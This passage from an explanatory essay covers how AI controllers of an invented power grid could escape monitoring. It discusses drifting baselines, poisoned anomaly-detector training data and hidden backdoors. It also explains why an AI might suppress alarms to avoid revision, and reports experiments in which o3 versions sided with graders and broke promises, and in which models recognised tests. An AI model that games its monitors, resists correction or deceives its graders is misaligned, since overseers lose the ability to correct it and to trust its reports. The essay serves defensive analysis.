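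An outer rule could do the same if it chose between controllers by their forecast errors on the live grid. It would favour the controller that capped the most solar power. The operator can reduce this risk by comparing controllers on recorded weather and demand, which the controllers cannot influence, and by penalising wasted energy.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendations. A grid operator could do this only in simulation, since there is only one real grid.

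### Measuring what the caps conceal

Germany has a similar measurement problem unrelated to AI. When electricity prices fall below zero, some owners of wind and solar plants reduce their output, but no official statistic records by how much. *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?* (Hirth, 2026) estimates the reduction by subtracting the plants' actual output from what the weather would have allowed.

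Hirth added back the cuts that grid operators had ordered, then fitted the weather model only to hours in which prices gave plants no reason to stop. Fitting it to all hours would have built the voluntary reductions into the model's expected output and hidden them. Hirth estimates that voluntary reductions in 2025 came to 2.1 terawatt-hours of wind and 0.6 of solar. As a check, the estimate was within about 1% of zero in hours with prices above €5 per megawatt-hour, when there should be no voluntary reductions. Any error in the weather model still counts as a reduction, so the method detects large reductions more reliably than small ones.

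The operator of the invented grid could use the same method to compare the forecast with what the solar farms could have produced, which would make the 420 megawatts visible again. Leaving out the capped hours would not work. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025), a British study, excludes periods of reduced output from both its models and its evaluation, which makes sense for testing how well a model predicts the wind. But if an AI caps farms mainly when clouds are hard to predict, a signpost that excludes the capped hours will cover mostly the hours that are easy to forecast.

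The operator also needs a complete record of the caps. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) covers Belgian offshore wind farms. The researchers had no record of when output was reduced for commercial reasons, so they had to guess, removing data where output was unusually low for the wind speed. On the invented grid, the AI's commands should go into a log that the AI cannot edit.

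### A baseline that moves with the problem

A trigger can also fail because of what the operator compares the readings with. Suppose the alarm fires when errors have grown by 36 megawatts, the gap between the original 300 and the 336-megawatt trigger considered earlier. Measured against the first day, growth of 40 megawatts a year sets it off after about 11 months. But if the operator compares today's level with the average of the last 90 days, that average is only about 45 days old, and the gap is

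40 × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ 5 megawatts

The gap stays at 5 megawatts however long the errors keep growing, so their growth never sets off the alarm. Errors would have to grow by about 290 megawatts a year to set it off.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data, distinguishes fixed, growing and sliding reference windows. The table shows how each would perform on the invented grid, ignoring noise.

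| Reference | Gap after one year | Gap after three years | 36 MW alarm fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the first day | 40 MW | 120 MW | After 11 months |
| Growing, with all readings so far | 20 MW | 60 MW | After 22 months |
| Sliding, last year | 20 MW | 20 MW | Never |
| Sliding, last 90 days | 5 MW | 5 MW | Never |

If the operator used a sliding comparison, checking each 90-day reading against the previous one, the alarm would sometimes go off, but mostly by chance because the readings are noisy. It would go off in about 20% of comparisons if errors were growing, and in 13% if they were not.

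Engineers can make the same mistake when they approve new versions of a model. If they accept any version that is no more than 2% worse than the last, the tenth replacement could be 22% worse than the original even though every version passed. They should therefore also compare each candidate with the first approved version.

### Manipulated data

An attacker could also exploit a sliding baseline. Growth of 40 megawatts a year is less than 1 megawatt a week, so if an attacker altered the readings that slowly, each week would look much like the one before. A fixed reference would reveal the total change. But if the attacker hid a real change by holding the readings steady, the false data would match the reference, and only a separate source of data could expose the change.

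Manipulated records can also weaken software that detects attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on data from a water treatment testbed to learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything unusual. The researchers then mixed attack records into the supposedly normal training data, in amounts equal to 1–10% of the original data.

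The damage varied greatly between detectors, and good performance on clean data did not predict which would be least affected. Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours were affected most, presumably because later attacks resembled the planted records. Adding random noise to normal records had little effect. An operator should therefore test a detector on deliberately contaminated data before buying it.

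The real damage could be worse, since Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on clean data. They tested contaminated archives but not slow manipulation of live readings, so their results don't show how well the detectors would work against it. Contamination could also happen without an attacker, if a missing label or a misaligned timestamp put the records of an old incident into the archive of normal operation.

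A model with a good service record can still be unsafe. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an attacker can plant a hidden flaw that a particular event later activates, and that the model appears to work normally until then. This is one reason to put safety limits in equipment separate from the AI.

### Incentives to avoid revision

So far the AI has suppressed its trigger only as a side effect, but its training could also reward it for doing so. Suppose a controller earns one point for every hour in service, and a revision takes it out of service for 30 days. Avoiding the revision is then worth 720 points. A search for the highest-scoring controller would favour one that kept the signpost low, even if the caps needed to do so lost it 500 points elsewhere.

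Theorists have studied this problem in general terms. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, notes that an agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist modification, because a modified version might pursue a different goal. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a case in which an agent has a reason to accept human control. If the agent is unsure whether an action is good, and a person knows better, letting the person stop it improves the expected result.

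For example, suppose an action is worth 10 points if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the AI puts the chance that it is good at 60%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Leaving the decision to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If the AI is 95% sure, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5, so deferring is only slightly better. If the person also makes the wrong decision 15% of the time, deferring is worth about 7.9, and the AI does better by avoiding human control. The argument for deferring depends on the AI being uncertain enough and the person being competent. It also assumes that the AI's goal matches the person's. If the AI's only goal is to stay in service, it gains nothing from learning what the person thinks.

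One response is to compensate the agent so that it scores the same whether or not people modify it. Soares and colleagues considered a version of this and found that such an agent would have no reason to keep its own shutdown mechanism working. For the grid, this suggests that the operator should not deduct points for time spent in revision and should make someone other than the agent responsible for maintaining the trigger. The same applies to people, since a supplier whose bonus depends on uptime has a reason to explain away an alarm.

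### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments suggest that training can teach language models to please whoever or whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and came from different stages of reinforcement learning. The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

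A model that follows its users' wishes and one that follows the grader behave identically as long as users and the grader agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents in which users and the grader disagreed. For example, in one copy's documents the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model's behaviour changed with the grader's supposed preference, it was following the grader.

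Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues use the term *grader* to include a monitor that watches a deployed model. They point out that a model might please a monitor for its own sake or to avoid modification, but their method does not distinguish between these motives. They also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, but they do not show that an AI running infrastructure would try to prevent a revision.

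This evidence has little bearing on a narrow controller, such as one that only sets a reserve or a chemical dose. Such a controller has no information about graders or revision procedures, so it can't plan to deceive them. But it can suppress its signpost through its ordinary actions, and an outer loop can select for that behaviour. Engineers can look for this by checking which of the controller's actions would change the reading.

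An agent based on a language model might also read the revision plan, learn the trigger value and write the report that engineers use to decide whether an alarm is real. For now, operators mostly use language models in business networks rather than for direct control, so the immediate risk is a misleading summary or a badly chosen data set. The risk would grow if operators let agents retrain controllers or manage the monitoring system.

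Checking each of an agent's actions separately may miss drift in its overall behavior. In a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), the share of low-risk actions fell from 72% to 26%, although the agent broke no rules. Comparing its behavior with a record from when it entered service revealed the change. Fernandez built this drift into the simulation, so it shows how such a change could escape notice but not how often real agents drift.

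### Defences and their costs

*A frozen reference* prevents slow changes from being treated as normal. On the invented grid, it should cover at least a full year so that the operator can compare winter with winter. Its main drawback is that it becomes outdated, so harmless changes such as new meters will eventually cause false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) proposes a monitor that can detect when the data have moved too far from the reference for a valid comparison, in which case people should collect more data or reset the reference.

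However, resetting the reference is risky. If the operator reset it every six months, errors would grow by only 20 megawatts between resets and never set off the 36-megawatt alarm. Two people should approve each reset, and the operator should keep the original reference so that it can measure the total change.

*Separately owned sensors* can reveal a change that doesn't show in the main data. A neighbouring grid operator or the regulator could own a few meters at important points. If two meters each have an independent daily error of 10 megawatts, the difference between their readings varies by about 14 megawatts a day, but its 30-day average varies by only about 2.6, so a lasting discrepancy of 10 megawatts would stand out.

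The operator has to pay for the meters, keep them calibrated and investigate disagreements that turn out to be harmless. The second set also needs its own software and communications, or one fault could affect both sets. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system permanent access to that network. A one-way link would stop an attacker from reaching the equipment through the monitor. But engineers could not use the link to adjust a sensor remotely, and it would still transmit false readings.

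*Signposts outside the AI's influence* keep working even if the AI changes the forecast error. The invented plan already includes one, since it also requires a revision once 2,000 megawatts of new solar has connected. At 1,000 megawatts a year, that happens after two years whatever the AI does to forecast errors. But solar capacity is only an indirect measure of the problem, so the operator may sometimes revise the rule needlessly. The AI could also affect solar capacity slightly, since developers may build less if it keeps capping their farms. The operator should therefore also monitor wasted energy, which would reveal the caps directly.

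*Scheduled tests* show whether the trigger works at all. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) describes a forecasting system for cloud computing whose early versions detected no change in any of four test scenarios because the threshold was too high for such noisy data. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers weakened the link between an input and the outcome in simulated data. Standard monitors, which tracked each quantity separately, gave at most occasional alerts, indistinguishable from noise.

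On the invented grid, engineers could copy a year of forecast errors and multiply each by 1.2. The standard deviation would rise from 300 to 360 megawatts, so the 343-megawatt trigger should fire. They should also test a slow increase in the errors, a change in only one kind of weather, and the AI's use of caps. The test should continue until the person responsible receives the alarm and begins the response.

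If a trigger breaks at a random time and engineers test it once a year, the fault will go unnoticed for six months on average. Monthly tests reduce that to about two weeks but take more staff time, and staff may start to assume that every alarm is a drill. Engineers must also keep the test data out of the live system. A language model that takes part in monitoring should not be able to tell when a test is under way. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test and acted accordingly.

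Finally, the trigger should not depend on *the AI's self-reported confidence*, which also has no weight in Dixon's delegation model. Written explanations are not a safe substitute, because they can leave out what influenced a decision. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader but never mentioned it.

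Ignoring a model's reported confidence may mean missing a useful early warning when that confidence is low. Engineers can investigate reports of low confidence, but a report of high confidence should never cancel or delay an alarm.
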